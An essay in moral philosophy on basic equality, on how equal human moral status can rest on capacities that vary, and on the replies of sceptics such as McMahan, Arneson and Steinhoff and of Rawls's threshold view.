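# Basic Equality: Why Human Worth Might Be Equal When the Capacities Behind It Are Not

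## How equal worth can rest on unequal capacities

Basic equality is the thesis that all, or nearly all, human beings have equal moral status. Lipshitz uses the term this way in *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality*, and Floris (2023) observes in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality* that hardly anyone denies the thesis. Justifying it is harder. When asked why a human being matters more than a lizard, most people point to capacities such as reasoning or moral choice. But people have these capacities to unequal degrees, and if the capacities give people their worth, it is not obvious why those who have more of them are not worth more.

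In this debate, "worth" mostly means moral status, and to have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering people have some reason to prevent for the animal's sake, regardless of the consequences for others. A fingernail has no moral status, so clipping one needs no justification. Full moral status, which nearly everyone attributes to ordinary adults, includes a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it, even to benefit others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help it and to treat it fairly. The entry takes full status to be the highest possible, which makes all who have it equal by definition. The same encyclopedia's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* also uses the word "full" but leaves open whether any status could be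 higher. This second usage is safer, because a definition cannot settle what a being with far greater powers than ours would be owed.

### Four claims in conflict

The difficulty comes from four claims, each plausible when taken alone.

1. All humans, or nearly all, have equal moral status.
2. Humans have their moral status because they have certain capacities, such as the capacity for rational agency.
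3. Humans have these capacities to different degrees.
4. If a capacity confers moral status, then having more of it confers more status.

The last three together imply that some humans have a higher status than others, which contradicts the opening claim.

One could deny the second claim and say that humans are equal simply because they are human, since nobody is more human than anybody else. In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) responds by imagining aliens that look like green slime but behave in complex ways and turn out to be capable of rational, autonomous agency. It would be wrong to refuse them respect merely because they belong to another species. So worth seems to depend on something the aliens and humans share, and a mental capacity is the natural candidate.

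The third claim is the ordinary observation that people's capacities differ. Some people reason better than others, and basing worth on a different capacity does not remove the variation. Floris points out that people also differ in how far they can care for others.

The remaining claim is that moral status rises with the property it is based on. Few writers state this claim, so it is easy to miss. *The problem of equal moral status* traces the whole puzzle to it and treats it as a general premise about value. On this premise, if a valuable property calls for a certain response to those who have it, differences in the property call for differences in the response. The resulting challenge, which Floris and others call the variations objection, is that people should have unequal worth if they have the property behind that worth to unequal degrees.

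Whether unequal capacities conflict with equal status also depends on how we describe the link between them. Philosophers often say that moral status "supervenes" on capacities, meaning that two beings cannot differ in status unless they differ in some capacity. This allows two people with different capacities to have the same status, so there is no conflict yet. The problem starts with the stronger idea that capacities ground status, meaning that a person has the status in virtue of having the capacities. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, recasts the problem in terms of grounding for different reasons, but the change is useful here too.

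The four claims are inconsistent, so at least one must be given up. Sceptics about equality reject the first. *Constructing moral equality* rejects the second and treats equality as part of a status that people confer on one another. Other philosophers accept that status has a ground in each individual but deny that it must vary as the ground varies. Still others look for a ground that does not vary.

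A scalar property is one that comes in degrees, like height or intelligence. A binary property is one that a thing either has or lacks, like being a prime number, and no prime is more prime than another. A range property is the binary property of having a scalar property within a given range. *Basic equality* illustrates this with two cities in the American state of Ohio. Columbus is in the middle of the state and Cincinnati is just across the river from Kentucky, yet both are equally in Ohio. Being inside the border is binary even though distance from it is scalar. The political philosopher John Rawls, who introduced the term "range property", proposed one as the basis of human equality. The analogy shows that things can have unequal amounts of one property while equally possessing another, but it does not show which of the two should determine anyone's moral status.

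### What equal worth leaves open

Equal worth is compatible with a great deal of inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) notes that someone could accept equal worth and still believe that each person ought simply to pursue her own advantage, or that the better off have no duty to help the worse off. But that person could not accept the aristocratic doctrine that lords are inherently superior to commoners and therefore ought to have greater rights. People who agree about basic equality also disagree about whether incomes should be equal.

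Equal worth requires different things under different moral theories. In the tradition of John Locke, it means that everyone starts with the same natural rights. For a utilitarian, who wants to bring about as much welfare as possible, it means that a given gain in welfare counts the same whoever receives it.

Equal moral status does not require the same treatment. A seven-year-old has full moral status on the usual view, and adults may still overrule her for her own good. The encyclopedia's entry on moral status also warns against inferring a being's status from how strong the reasons are to save it. Death may harm an adult human far more than it harms a rabbit, and that alone could make the reason to save the human stronger, even if the two had the same status. Similarly, it may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than a stranger's, though the two children have the same status.

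Arneson distinguishes the worth that people earn by how they act from the unearned worth that they have simply as human persons. A believer in basic equality can accept that one life may be much more admirable than another, and that a person may forfeit some rights through bad conduct, because the thesis concerns the status people have before anyone considers their conduct. Differences in capacity are harder to set aside, since most people did little to earn their capacities.

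### From animals to human inequality

The modern form of the problem comes from an argument about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer asked what could justify giving every human, and no animal, a specially protected status. A common answer is that humans have superior mental capacities. Arneson draws two objections to this answer from Singer's work.

One problem is that any realistic test of the relevant capacities will place some humans below some animals. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, remarked in the late eighteenth century that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a month-old infant. A defender of the common answer might reply that nobody can fairly compare intelligence across species, but then human abilities are only different from those of animals, not superior to them, and the justification still fails.

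Arneson finds the other objection more troubling. If greater mental capacity gives humans a higher status than chimpanzees, then by the same reasoning it should give some humans a higher status than others. Arneson calls this the Singer Problem. Solving it requires a principle that gives humans a higher status than other animals because of their superior cognitive capacities, but also gives all human persons the same status even though their cognitive capacities differ. Singer himself avoids the problem by giving up the claim that humans have a special status and counting equal interests equally, whoever has them.

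McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, makes much the same division, into a "separation problem" and an "equality problem". The separation problem is to defend the view that all human beings are owed a different and higher kind of consideration than other animals are. The equality problem is to show how all human beings can be owed it equally. Like Arneson, McMahan doubts that either problem has a satisfactory solution. Someone who gave up on separation, and accepted that the line between higher and lower status does not follow the species boundary, would still need to explain why everybody above the line is equal.

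For this reason, philosophers in this debate usually call those above the line "persons" rather than "humans". McMahan defines a person as an individual whose psychological capacities exceed a certain threshold of self-consciousness and minimal rationality. By this definition, the slime-like aliens would be persons, but a newborn baby would not, even though it is human.

A great many moral theories face the equality problem in some form:

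- Kantian ethics forbids treating rational agents merely as means, and the capacity for rational agency seems to come in degrees.
- Robert Nozick, a modern defender of Lockean rights, bases those rights partly on the ability to guide one's life by an overall conception of how to live, which some people have more of than others.
- Arneson also sketches a "Threshold Utilitarianism", on which a small child's pleasure in a piece of candy counts for more than an identical pleasure in a monkey because the child has passed a certain cognitive level. Such a view must explain why passing that level by a wide margin adds nothing further.

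A theory can avoid the problem by not implying that everyone has equal worth. On David Gauthier's account, moral rules are constraints that self-interested agents would find it rational to agree to, so beings that can do little to benefit or threaten others will receive little consideration. Gauthier therefore has no equal status to explain, though many would regard that as a reason to reject his theory.

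### An example with numbers

To compare the options, suppose that a single score measures whatever capacity is relevant to moral status. In this invented example, an animal scores 15, three humans score 40, 60 and 90, and a mind far superior to any human mind scores 900.

| Being | Score | Worth if proportional (first human = 1) | One threshold, at 30 | Two thresholds, at 30 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
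| Animal | 15 | 0.375 | Below the line | Below both lines |
| First human | 40 | 1 | Equal status | Middle status |
| Second human | 60 | 1.5 | Equal status | Middle status |
| Third human | 90 | 2.25 | Equal status | Middle status |
| Superior mind | 900 | 22.5 | Equal status | Higher status |

If worth is proportional to the score, the third human has 90/40, or 2.25, times the worth of the first, and the superior mind has ten times the worth of the third. McMahan describes two things this ratio might mean in practice. It might set how strongly each individual is protected against being sacrificed for others. If preventing 100 units of harm were just enough to justify killing the first human, it would take 225 units to justify killing the third and 2,250 to justify killing the superior mind. Or it might set how much each individual's interests count, so that an hour of pain for the third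 human would matter as much as 2.25 hours of the same pain for the first.

These ratios should not be taken too seriously, because any single score for rational agency presupposes some way of adding together different abilities, such as noticing features of one's surroundings, weighing reasons, forming intentions and carrying them out. The zero point is also arbitrary. If we add 100 to every score, the third human has only 190/140, or about 1.36, times the worth of the first. But the order stays the same, and the variations objection depends only on the order. Even if worth rose with the square root of the score, or more slowly still, the third human would still have more worth than the first.

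A single threshold at 30 instead makes the three humans and the superior mind equal, and places the animal below them. This fits common opinion about humans and animals fairly well, but it treats the numbers oddly. The 25-point gap between the animal and the first human gives them different status, while the larger gap of 50 points between the first and third humans has no effect.

The position of the line is also hard to defend. Any threshold above 15 and no higher than 40 would sort these five beings in the same way, but a threshold of 30 would also separate a being who scores 29 from one who scores 31. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* states the general worry that it seems arbitrary to give a status to those who have a property to a specific degree and withhold it from those who have very slightly less. This arbitrariness objection is separate from the variations objection,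 which concerns differences above the line. A convincing reason for putting the line at exactly 30 would not explain why beings who score 40 and 90 count the same.

A second threshold at 500 keeps the humans equal to one another and puts the superior mind above them. Anyone who accepts the threshold at 30 but rejects the one at 500 needs to explain why, because the reason for ranking humans above the animal was that a large enough difference in capacity makes a difference in status. McMahan allows that aliens with capacities substantially higher than any human's might be more inviolable than humans, meaning better protected against being sacrificed for the greater good.

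All three humans in the example score above the lower threshold, but not all real human beings would. A newborn, or an adult with a very severe cognitive impairment, might score 10. Including them would require lowering the threshold to 10, which would also include the animal that scores 15. This is a problem of scope, about who has the higher status at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of existing theories concludes that none has fully solved it. Solving it would still leave the equality problem, which is to explain why the human who scores 90 is worth no more than the human who scores 40.

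## The sceptical view that worth varies with capacity

One answer to the equality problem is that a human who scores 90 on the relevant capacities is worth more than a human who scores 40. A more cautious answer is that nobody has yet found a good reason to think them equal. Someone who gives the cautious answer can still believe in equality, much as a mathematician can still believe a conjecture after every attempted proof has failed. Arneson and McMahan are both cautious sceptics, though their arguments have encouraged others to go further.

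### Height, saints and villains

Arneson imagines a morality in which height determines status. Taller is better, and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. The doctrine is not incoherent, but it does not explain why someone seven feet tall does not outrank someone barely over six. Replying that both are over six feet only repeats the rule. Arneson uses the analogy to criticise Kantian ethics, and makes a similar objection to Rawls's threshold.

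The analogy is slightly unfair, because part of the absurdity comes from the choice of height. Rational agency might have a structure that height lacks. A person who can understand what a promise is can make promises and owe things to others, while reaching six feet brings no comparable change. So the analogy shows only that believers in equality owe an explanation, which they may be able to give.

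The line is also absurd because it is so thin, since a quarter of an inch should not decide anyone's standing. Arneson therefore allows believers in equality to draw a thick line. Beings below a certain level of rational capacity are definitely not persons, beings above a much higher level definitely are, and those in between are "near-persons". If the two levels are far enough apart, the difference in capacity between persons and non-persons clearly matters.

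The problem also arises higher on the scale. Just above the grey area are what Arneson calls marginal persons, and far above them are saints with a genius for moral insight. To illustrate the lower end, Arneson mentions the villains in Clint Eastwood's *Dirty Harry* films, who seem bad by nature rather than deaf to their conscience. Arneson grants that this is a crass way to see anyone, but can find no mistake in the claim that the gap in rational agency between the most perceptive saint and the most unreflective villain matters as much to moral status as the gap between a marginal person and a near-person.

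This question is harder to answer than the one about height. To make the lower boundary believable, the egalitarian had to widen it until the difference in capacity was large enough to matter. But the difference between the villain and the saint may be even larger. Forfeited rights are irrelevant because the claim is about capacities, not conduct. Counting affection as well as reason does not help either, because people also differ in affection.

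### Whether all killings are equally wrong

McMahan tests equality in the case of killing, where common opinion supports it more firmly than almost anywhere else. The "equal wrongness thesis" holds that how wrong it is to kill a person does not depend on the victim's age, temperament, intelligence or virtue, or on how much the victim loses by dying. On this view, murdering a gloomy old man is as wrong as murdering a cheerful young one.

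The thesis applies only to persons, and only to wrongful killings of people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. It compares only killings in which the killers have similar states of mind, since intending a death may be worse than foreseeing it as a side effect. It also sets aside the manner of death. Killing someone in a way that causes agony may be worse than killing the same person painlessly, but McMahan says this is because the killer commits two wrongs.

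In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan tried to accommodate the thesis with a two-tiered account, in which a "threshold of respect" divides individuals by their psychological capacities. Below the threshold, the wrongness of killing varies with the strength of the victim's interest in continuing to live. (McMahan measures this by the victim's "time-relative interest", which gives a future good less weight when the individual has only weak psychological ties to its future self.) Above the threshold, killing is wrong because it fails to respect the victim's worth, which is the same for everyone. So it would normally be worse to kill a dog with ten good years ahead of it than one with a month, but no worse to kill a person with ten good years ahead than one with a month.

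The philosopher Tim Mulgan objected to this in a review of the book. According to Mulgan, McMahan describes a natural world in which properties come in degrees, and then adds Kantian convictions that require a sharp boundary between persons and everything else. Mulgan called this "an essentially unstable combination". McMahan replies that Mulgan is obviously right, and adds that the same problem has always troubled theories of human equality. He then sets out seven challenges to his own account:

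1. **Variation above the line.** This is the variations objection applied to killing. Differences in capacity among persons should affect how wrong it is to kill them.
2. **Growing up.** Everyone starts life below the threshold, and children's minds develop gradually. It is implausible that a small step in development suddenly turns a child into the moral equal of adults.
3. **The position of the line.** This is the problem of scope again. No threshold takes in very young children without also taking in some animals, such as chimpanzees.
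4. **Lesser harms.** Breaking someone's leg is worse than breaking their toe. Death usually takes far more from a 20-year-old than from a 90-year-old, so it seems arbitrary to say that the size of the harm matters in every case except killing.
5. **Unconsciousness.** It is worse to knock someone out for a year than for a day. But the victim loses the good things in conscious life, which is also what a dead person loses.
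6. **Very short futures.** If a person is certain to die within a minute or an hour anyway, killing them to save someone else does not seem as wrong as killing a person with decades to live.
7. **Rescue and permissible killing.** Suppose a runaway train will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it onto one of two side tracks. A 20-year-old is stuck on one and a 90-year-old on the other. Many people would send the train towards the 90-year-old, who has less to lose. If the size of the loss matters here, why would it not matter when the killing is wrongful?

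McMahan finds all seven powerful, though he mentions a possible reply about very short futures. Perhaps it is not wrong at all to kill a person with a minute to live in order to save someone else, in which case the thesis does not apply. But then the amount of life left helps to determine whether a killing is permissible, and it is even stranger that this amount has no effect on how wrong an impermissible killing is.

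McMahan traces most of these difficulties to Mulgan's point about degrees. However, four of them, from lesser harms onwards, depend on how much the victim loses rather than how capable the victim is. Someone could accept all four and still believe in equal worth by holding that a year of good life counts the same whoever loses it. Killing a young person would then be worse than killing an old one only because it takes more years. Of the seven difficulties, only the challenge about variation above the line directly suggests that some persons have more worth than others.

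Karhu, in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, attacks the equal wrongness thesis without ranking anybody. The argument uses two equivalences. Killing someone is as wrong as knocking them unconscious until they die, if it takes the same amount of conscious life. And knocking someone unconscious for the last month of their life is as wrong as doing so for a month in the middle. If the equal wrongness thesis is also true, killing a person with fifty good years left is as wrong as killing a person with one month left. By the first equivalence, killing the person with one month left is as wrong as making someone unconscious for their last month, and by the second, it is as wrong as making someone unconscious for a month in mid-life. Karhu rejects the thesis because it is absurd to equate a month of unconsciousness with the loss of fifty years.

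A defender of the thesis will most likely deny that death and permanent unconsciousness are equivalent, for example by saying that only death ends the victim's existence. Karhu responds by imagining a button that splits a pedestrian, like an amoeba, into two people, one on each side of the road, so that a car can pass safely between them. The original pedestrian has arguably ceased to exist, but pressing the button seems nothing like running the pedestrian over. This is some evidence that ending a person's existence is not in itself what makes killing so bad, though the argument relies on disputed views about personal identity.

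Karhu also points out that the thesis compares acts one at a time, which somewhat weakens the train example. Two killings might be equally hard to justify on their own, and it could still be right to choose one over the other when somebody has to die. McMahan can still ask why the victim's loss should matter in one setting and not the other, but saying that it does is not contradictory.

These questions have legal consequences. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against legislation that would have allowed the state to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. It reasoned that human life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. Karhu uses the case to show that, if the thesis is true, the objection to killing the passengers is no weaker because they would almost certainly die soon anyway.

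### A tier in the middle

To meet some of the challenges, McMahan adds a second threshold. Individuals below the lower threshold are conscious but clearly lack self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy. It is permissible to trade their interests against one another, considering only how strong each interest is. Individuals above the higher threshold clearly have all three capacities and enjoy "maximum inviolability". Others may not deliberately kill an innocent member of this group except to prevent vastly greater harm to other innocent members.

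The tier between the two thresholds contains very young children, some adults with severe cognitive impairments and some of the higher animals. Their protection against being sacrificed rises with their capacities. Just above the lower threshold, the harm prevented would need to be only slightly greater than the harm done. This requirement grows steadily until, just below the higher threshold, it is almost as strict as for full persons. In his book, McMahan had suggested a cruder version that gave everyone in the middle tier the same status.

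The new tier deals fairly well with the challenge about growing up. A child's status no longer changes abruptly, because by the time she reaches the higher threshold she is already almost as inviolable as an adult. The tier also makes the problem of where to put the line less serious. Some humans still fall below full status, which conflicts with common opinion, but they have protections they would lack if beings below a single threshold mattered only for their interests. McMahan adds that a young child may have further protection because injuries in childhood can harm the person she will become.

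However, the addition does not address variation among those at the top. The three-tiered account gives the same inviolability to someone who has only just passed the higher threshold and to the most capable person alive, so Arneson's question about height still applies. The challenges about harm also remain.

It also creates a new difficulty. Suppose one person is just above the higher threshold and many individuals are just below it. If we may sacrifice the person to save the others, the higher threshold gives very little protection to those above it. If we may not, a tiny difference in capacity makes one individual more important than any number of others. McMahan thinks both answers are hard to accept. He could make the second less extreme by letting a very large number of those just below outweigh one person. But the threshold would then work more like a steep part of a continuous slope,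 and there would be less reason to insist that worth stops rising with capacity above it.

One could also respond by keeping the equality of persons and giving up the claim that they have a much higher status than animals. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that no coherent view can combine the two, and treats this as a reason to reject the superiority of persons. The argument from degrees therefore does not by itself favour inequality among humans. It gives us a reason to give up either equality or superiority, and the choice depends on which is more credible to begin with.

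### Grading everyone

If the equal wrongness thesis fails, McMahan sees two ways to replace it. One is to apply the rule for individuals below the lower threshold to everyone, so that only the consequences for interests matter and nobody has any special protection against being sacrificed. The other is to extend the middle tier in both directions, which would remove the thresholds. The constraints on harming an individual would then become stronger in proportion to its psychological capacities, from the simplest animals to the most gifted humans.

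Like proportional worth in the earlier example, this fully graded view has two versions. Higher capacities might make a killing worse regardless of what the victim stands to lose, or they might give more weight to the victim's interest in continuing to live. Neither version has a line, so neither has to explain why differences in capacity above it don't affect worth. The view also needs no separate explanation for children, who gain status as their minds develop.

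McMahan nevertheless calls the view elitist and "profoundly counterintuitive". He also objects that weighting people's interests would require a scale with both a lower and an upper limit, and nobody can determine an upper limit to human psychological capacity. This second objection seems weaker, because if the weights are ratios between one person and another, as in the earlier numerical example, the scale needs a meaningful zero but not a maximum.

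McMahan has more sympathy for a view that grades people by moral worthiness, meaning the goodness of their deeds, their character or both. The idea that the good ought to fare better than the wicked is very old, and he finds it in the biblical books of Job and Ecclesiastes. He asks his students to imagine that they can save either a virtuous person or a murderer of the same age, and then that they must divert a train towards one of the two. The murderer feels no remorse, but he has received the punishment he deserved and is no longer dangerous. McMahan reports that the students all agree they ought to save the virtuous person in the first case and kill the murderer in the second.

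McMahan gathered these answers informally in the classroom, and he does not report how many students he asked or exactly how he worded the questions. The answers still suggest that the preference for the virtuous person is common and does not depend on a wish to punish or to prevent further crimes, since the details of the case exclude both motives.

This preference does not by itself establish unequal worth. McMahan also has to assume that what matters in deciding whom to save matters to the wrongness of killing, as in the challenge about rescue. If so, it is worse to murder a good person than a bad one. But someone who accepts this could still say that the bad person has less of what Arneson calls earned worth, but the same unearned worth as a person as anyone else.

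Another of McMahan's examples makes that reply harder to defend. A young man would happily do serious harm if he could get away with it, but prudently refrains for fear of punishment. McMahan expects many people to prefer saving an elderly saint over saving him. Since the young man may have done nothing wrong, this preference seems to depend on his character rather than his deeds, and people owe their characters partly to genes and upbringing that they did not choose. If character can affect a person's worth, the boundary between earned and unearned worth is less clear than believers in equality need it to be.

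### Philosophers who accept unequal worth

Stan Husi, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, goes beyond McMahan and concludes that people are almost certainly not moral equals. In UWM's *Are we truly equal?*, an article by the university about his work, Husi describes four conditions that a successful defence of equality would have to meet:

- The quality that gives people their status must be significant. All humans are more than an inch tall, but nobody would base their worth on that.
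- Everyone must have it in the same amount.
- There must be no other significant quality that people have in unequal amounts. Even if everybody were equally rational, for example, they might still differ in intelligence.
- If the quality is having more than a certain amount of something, there must be no second, higher threshold that is equally significant.

The condition about other qualities is Husi's most important addition to the argument so far. Many philosophers, he thinks, stop after finding a significant quality that everyone shares equally. But sharing that quality equally gives people equal status only if no quality they have unequally also counts. Suppose people differed in ten other qualities, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of affecting their status. The chance that none of them did would be 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. These figures are invented,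 but they show how someone could conclude that some inequality "almost certainly" matters without being sure that any particular one does.

Such a calculation is weak because it assumes that the chances are independent. A believer in equality might have a general reason to think that only personhood affects status, and a good reason of this kind would rule out all ten qualities at once. Husi's condition therefore makes it harder to defend equality by examining one quality at a time, but it is less of a problem for a principled argument that all further qualities are irrelevant.

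Husi also appeals to a rescue case in which he would save Gandhi rather than Hitler from a sinking ship. He says the choice should be impossible if the two were moral equals. This does not follow, because a reason to favour one person, such as a parent's reason to save his own child, need not reflect any difference in status.

*Waldron on the "Basic Equality" of Hitler and Schweitzer* (Steinhoff 2019) focuses on a similar case. Hitler and the philanthropic doctor Albert Schweitzer are in the sea beside your lifeboat, and you can save only one. You know that Hitler will never hurt anyone again, though not because he has repented. Steinhoff thinks you should obviously save Schweitzer. He also thinks that believers in equality would have to toss a coin, which he considers silly.

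Jeremy Waldron, who defends basic equality in *One Another's Equals* (2017), responded to an earlier version of the case by arguing that equality still allows people to denounce and punish Hitler, and perhaps to kill him to prevent further crimes. Steinhoff answers that none of this is happening in the lifeboat. Someone who rescues Schweitzer and leaves a cat to drown is not punishing the cat, and someone can leave Hitler to drown without punishing him either. Prevention is also irrelevant, because in the example Hitler will do no more harm.

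Steinhoff himself raises a stronger reply, that Hitler forfeited his right to life through his crimes. If only Schweitzer has this right, that could explain the choice to save him even if the two men have equal worth. Steinhoff therefore changes the case so that Schweitzer has waived his own right. Schweitzer tells you that if you believe in equality and want to toss a coin, he will accept the result. Now neither man has a right to life, but it seems even clearer that you should save Schweitzer. Steinhoff concludes that the only remaining explanation is Schweitzer's greater moral worth.

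That conclusion does not follow from the lifeboat case alone. Schweitzer's offer is another generous act, and it may seem even clearer that you should save him simply because he now seems even more deserving. The preference would then reflect his merit, which Steinhoff himself distinguishes from the kind of worth that is supposed to be equal. Steinhoff knows of a similar defence based on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of "recognition respect", the respect owed to someone simply as a person rather than esteem for conduct or character. He rejects this defence on grounds he gave in an earlier essay, and his argument from the lifeboat case depends on them.

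Neither rescue case shows that worth varies with capacity. Hitler presumably had the basic capacities for reasoning and choice that most adults have. He differs from Schweitzer and Gandhi in what he did, and perhaps in the character behind it. Ranking people by virtue would put a kind person of modest intelligence above a brilliant and cruel one, while ranking them by intelligence would do the reverse. The intuitions that make unequal worth most attractive therefore do not support the ranking by capacity that the variations objection seems to imply.

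### Consequences for killing, rescue and lesser harms

To see what the sceptical view would mean in practice, suppose that in the earlier numerical example the human who scores 40 is young and has 60 good years ahead, while the human who scores 90 is middle-aged and has 30. The table compares how wrong it would be to kill each of them on four views. Each row uses different units, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

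| View of killing | Score 40, 60 years left | Score 90, 30 years left | Which killing is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wrongness | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Years lost, counted equally for everyone | 60 | 30 | Killing the younger person |
| Capacity alone | 1 | 2.25 | Killing the more capable person |
| Years lost, weighted by capacity | 60 | 67.5 | Killing the more capable person |

On the view in the second row, killings are not all equally wrong, but people still have equal worth. On the views in the last two rows, neither wrongness nor worth is equal, and killing the more capable person is worse even though that person loses half as many years. If the weighted view were applied to rescue, a lifeguard who could reach only one of the two should let the younger person drown because the other has a better mind. This conclusion is much harder to accept than saving Schweitzer before Hitler.

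The results look even worse for small harms. Suppose the less capable person has a two-hour headache, the more capable person has an equally painful one-hour headache, and there is one painkiller. On the weighted view, the first headache counts as 2 and the second as 2.25, so the pill should go to the person who would suffer for half as long. McMahan finds the implications seriously counterintuitive whether the weights depend on capacity or on virtue. A sceptic could avoid them by saying that unequal worth affects only killing, but would then have to explain why status matters when someone is killed and not when someone is in pain. McMahan criticised the equal wrongness thesis for a similar kind of arbitrariness.

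Critics often fear that the view would also excuse racism or cruelty, and here the sceptics have better answers. Husi says that white supremacists are wrong because race has nothing to do with anything that might give a person worth, so racism fails his test of significance. Steinhoff points out that a ten-dollar bill is worth less than a hundred-dollar bill without being worthless. Lesser worth is compatible with strict limits on how others may treat someone, just as people should save Schweitzer before a cat but may not torture the cat for fun. Lippert-Rasmussen is more cautious in *Wrongful Discrimination Without Equal, Basic Moral Status*. He claims only that we cannot rule out that people are unequal, so he offers two accounts of why discrimination is wrong that do not assume equality.

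These answers protect people from mistreatment based on irrelevant traits, but they give less protection to people who have less of a trait the sceptic considers relevant. If worth depends on rational capacity, someone with a moderate intellectual disability would have a weaker claim to rescue than other people, and the irrelevance of race would not change that. McMahan also warns that even if such a view were true, some people would almost certainly distort it to justify terrible things if many came to believe it. This is a good reason to be careful about promoting the view, but it is not evidence that the view is false.

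Arneson considers whether practical reasons could restore equal treatment. The proposal starts by presuming that everyone should be treated equally unless there is a relevant reason for a difference. People are also bad judges of one another's rational capacities, which have many dimensions and are hard to measure, and prejudice makes their judgements worse. A government that tried to rank its citizens would make many mistakes, so it would do better to give them all the same legal protection.

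Arneson doubts that this captures what most people mean by equality, since they do not value it only as a useful tool. It also fails where there is little uncertainty about someone's capacities. Doctors can often tell that a person with advanced dementia has lost most of her ability to reason, but the law still promises her equal protection. McMahan finds it virtually unthinkable either to accept that equality is merely a useful belief or to abandon it altogether, though he admits that he cannot supply the foundations it seems to need.

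## The threshold view that everyone above a minimum counts equally

The best-known attempt to supply such foundations is the threshold view, on which everyone with at least a minimum of the relevant capacity has the same status. Rawls (1999) gave the view its modern form in a few pages of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971.

Rawls asks a narrower question than McMahan does. He wants to know which beings are entitled to equal justice, including the same basic rights and liberties, and he thinks we can answer this without assessing anyone's intrinsic worth. A sceptic can still ask why people with more of the relevant capacity do not have stronger rights.

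### Rawls's two moral powers

Rawls answers that "moral persons" are entitled to equal justice. A moral person has two capacities, which philosophers now usually call the moral powers. One is the capacity for a conception of the good, which Rawls understands as a rational plan of life. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, a desire to act on fair principles, normally strong enough to affect how the person acts. A woman who arranges her life around training to become a nurse is pursuing a conception of the good. If she also declares all her income for tax because she thinks everyone should pay their share, she is acting from a sense of justice.

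Rawls chooses these two powers because they are roughly what people would need to take part in the agreement on which he bases justice. He imagines people agreeing on the rules of their society in an "original position", where nobody knows their own talents or social class. They would need some aims of their own, or they would have no reason to care what the rules were, and they would need to be able to keep to the rules afterwards. Rawls writes that "those who can give justice are owed justice", and his definition of the two powers doesn't mention species.

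Rawls sets the requirements low. He says that no race or recognised group of human beings fails to meet them, and that only scattered individuals do. The potential to develop the two powers is enough, so infants qualify before they can plan or be fair. Rawls claims that having the powers is sufficient for equal justice, but leaves open whether it is necessary. He adds that even if it were, withholding justice from those who lack the powers would be unwise in practice. He says that people who lack them more or less permanently "may present a difficulty", but does not examine it.

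Differences above the minimum can still affect the benefits people receive. Rawls treats an unusually strong sense of justice, such as a talent for applying principles to hard cases, as a natural asset like any other ability. An exceptionally impartial person might become a judge and enjoy the benefits of the office. Rawls's "difference principle" would allow these unequal benefits only if they helped the worst off. But the judge would have the same freedom of speech and the same vote as everyone else.

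### Points inside a circle

Rawls illustrates a range property with the points inside a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1 and its centre is at (0, 0), a point (x, y) is inside it whenever x² + y² is less than 1. The sum is 0 for the centre, 0.72 for (0.6, 0.6) and 0.97 for (0.9, 0.4). These points are at different distances from the centre, but none is more inside the circle than the others. The point (0.8, 0.7), with a sum of 1.13, is outside.

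To be a moral person, someone must reach the minimum for both moral powers. Rawls gives no numbers, but suppose we could score each power out of 100 and the minimum for each were 30. Someone with scores of 35 and 80 would be a moral person, and so would someone with 95 and 95. Someone with 90 and 20 would not, because a high score in one power doesn't make up for a low score in the other.

The circle, like the example of the cities in Ohio, shows that the idea is coherent but not that any particular range is important. Scoring between 50 and 100 is also a range property, and so is scoring between 30 and 40. Ranges are useful in ordinary life because there is usually some reason for them. *Misadventures of Sentience* (Zuolo, 2019) gives the example of voting rights, which adults have equally although their ability to vote well varies. One reason for this is that a government could easily abuse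 a test of its citizens' political judgement. Zuolo accepts that we may use a range property when we have reasons to treat different cases alike, so the threshold view needs a reason of that kind.

Rawls knew that his solution might seem too easy, and asked why anyone had thought that natural differences undermine equality. He believed that people take for granted a theory that tells us to maximise something. If the aim is to produce as much satisfaction as possible, people's productivity and capacity for satisfaction matter, and the greatest total might require unequal rights. Rawls's own theory doesn't maximise anything, so it gives us no reason to look for such differences. This explains well why a utilitarian might give people unequal rights, but it is less convincing as a general explanation, because the Kantian and Lockean theories that Arneson criticises face the same problem without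 being maximising theories.

Rawls also considers doing without a natural basis for equality, so that "all people are equal" only means that we should treat people alike unless we can justify an exception. He objects that this puts no limit on what may count as a justification, so even a society with slaves or castes could satisfy it. We would also still need a way to decide which beings the presumption applies to, since nobody applies it to stones, and a natural basis is supposed to provide one.

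### Where the line falls, and what happens above it

Arneson agrees that Rawls's two powers are relevant to moral status and that Rawls is "on the right track", but he objects to the threshold. He argues that Rawls never says how much of either power is enough, and that it is unclear where anyone could draw the line without being arbitrary. He also argues that Rawls gives no plausible reason why having more of the powers should make no difference above it.

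To make the second complaint more precise, Arneson looks at the sense of justice alone. Its two parts, a disposition to do what one thinks is fair and an ability to work out what is fair, both vary from person to person. One person might keep a promise only when it is easy, while another keeps it even at great personal sacrifice. One might accept whatever rules her neighbours follow, while another notices that the rules are unfair to outsiders. If these capacities are what entitle people to justice, it is hard to see why differences in them should stop counting above the minimum. Arneson's thick line makes the boundary less abrupt, but it does not answer this objection, and we would still have to decide where the grey area begins and ends.

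Rawls anticipates part of this. He admits that the idea of moral personality is vague and that the minimum may be troublesome, but he prefers to settle such questions when a definite moral problem comes up. He also warns against confusing a vague minimum with the thesis that basic rights should vary with ability, which seems right. Even if we cannot say exactly when a child becomes able to make a binding promise, people who are better at keeping promises do not therefore have stronger rights. But his reply helps only with where to set the minimum.

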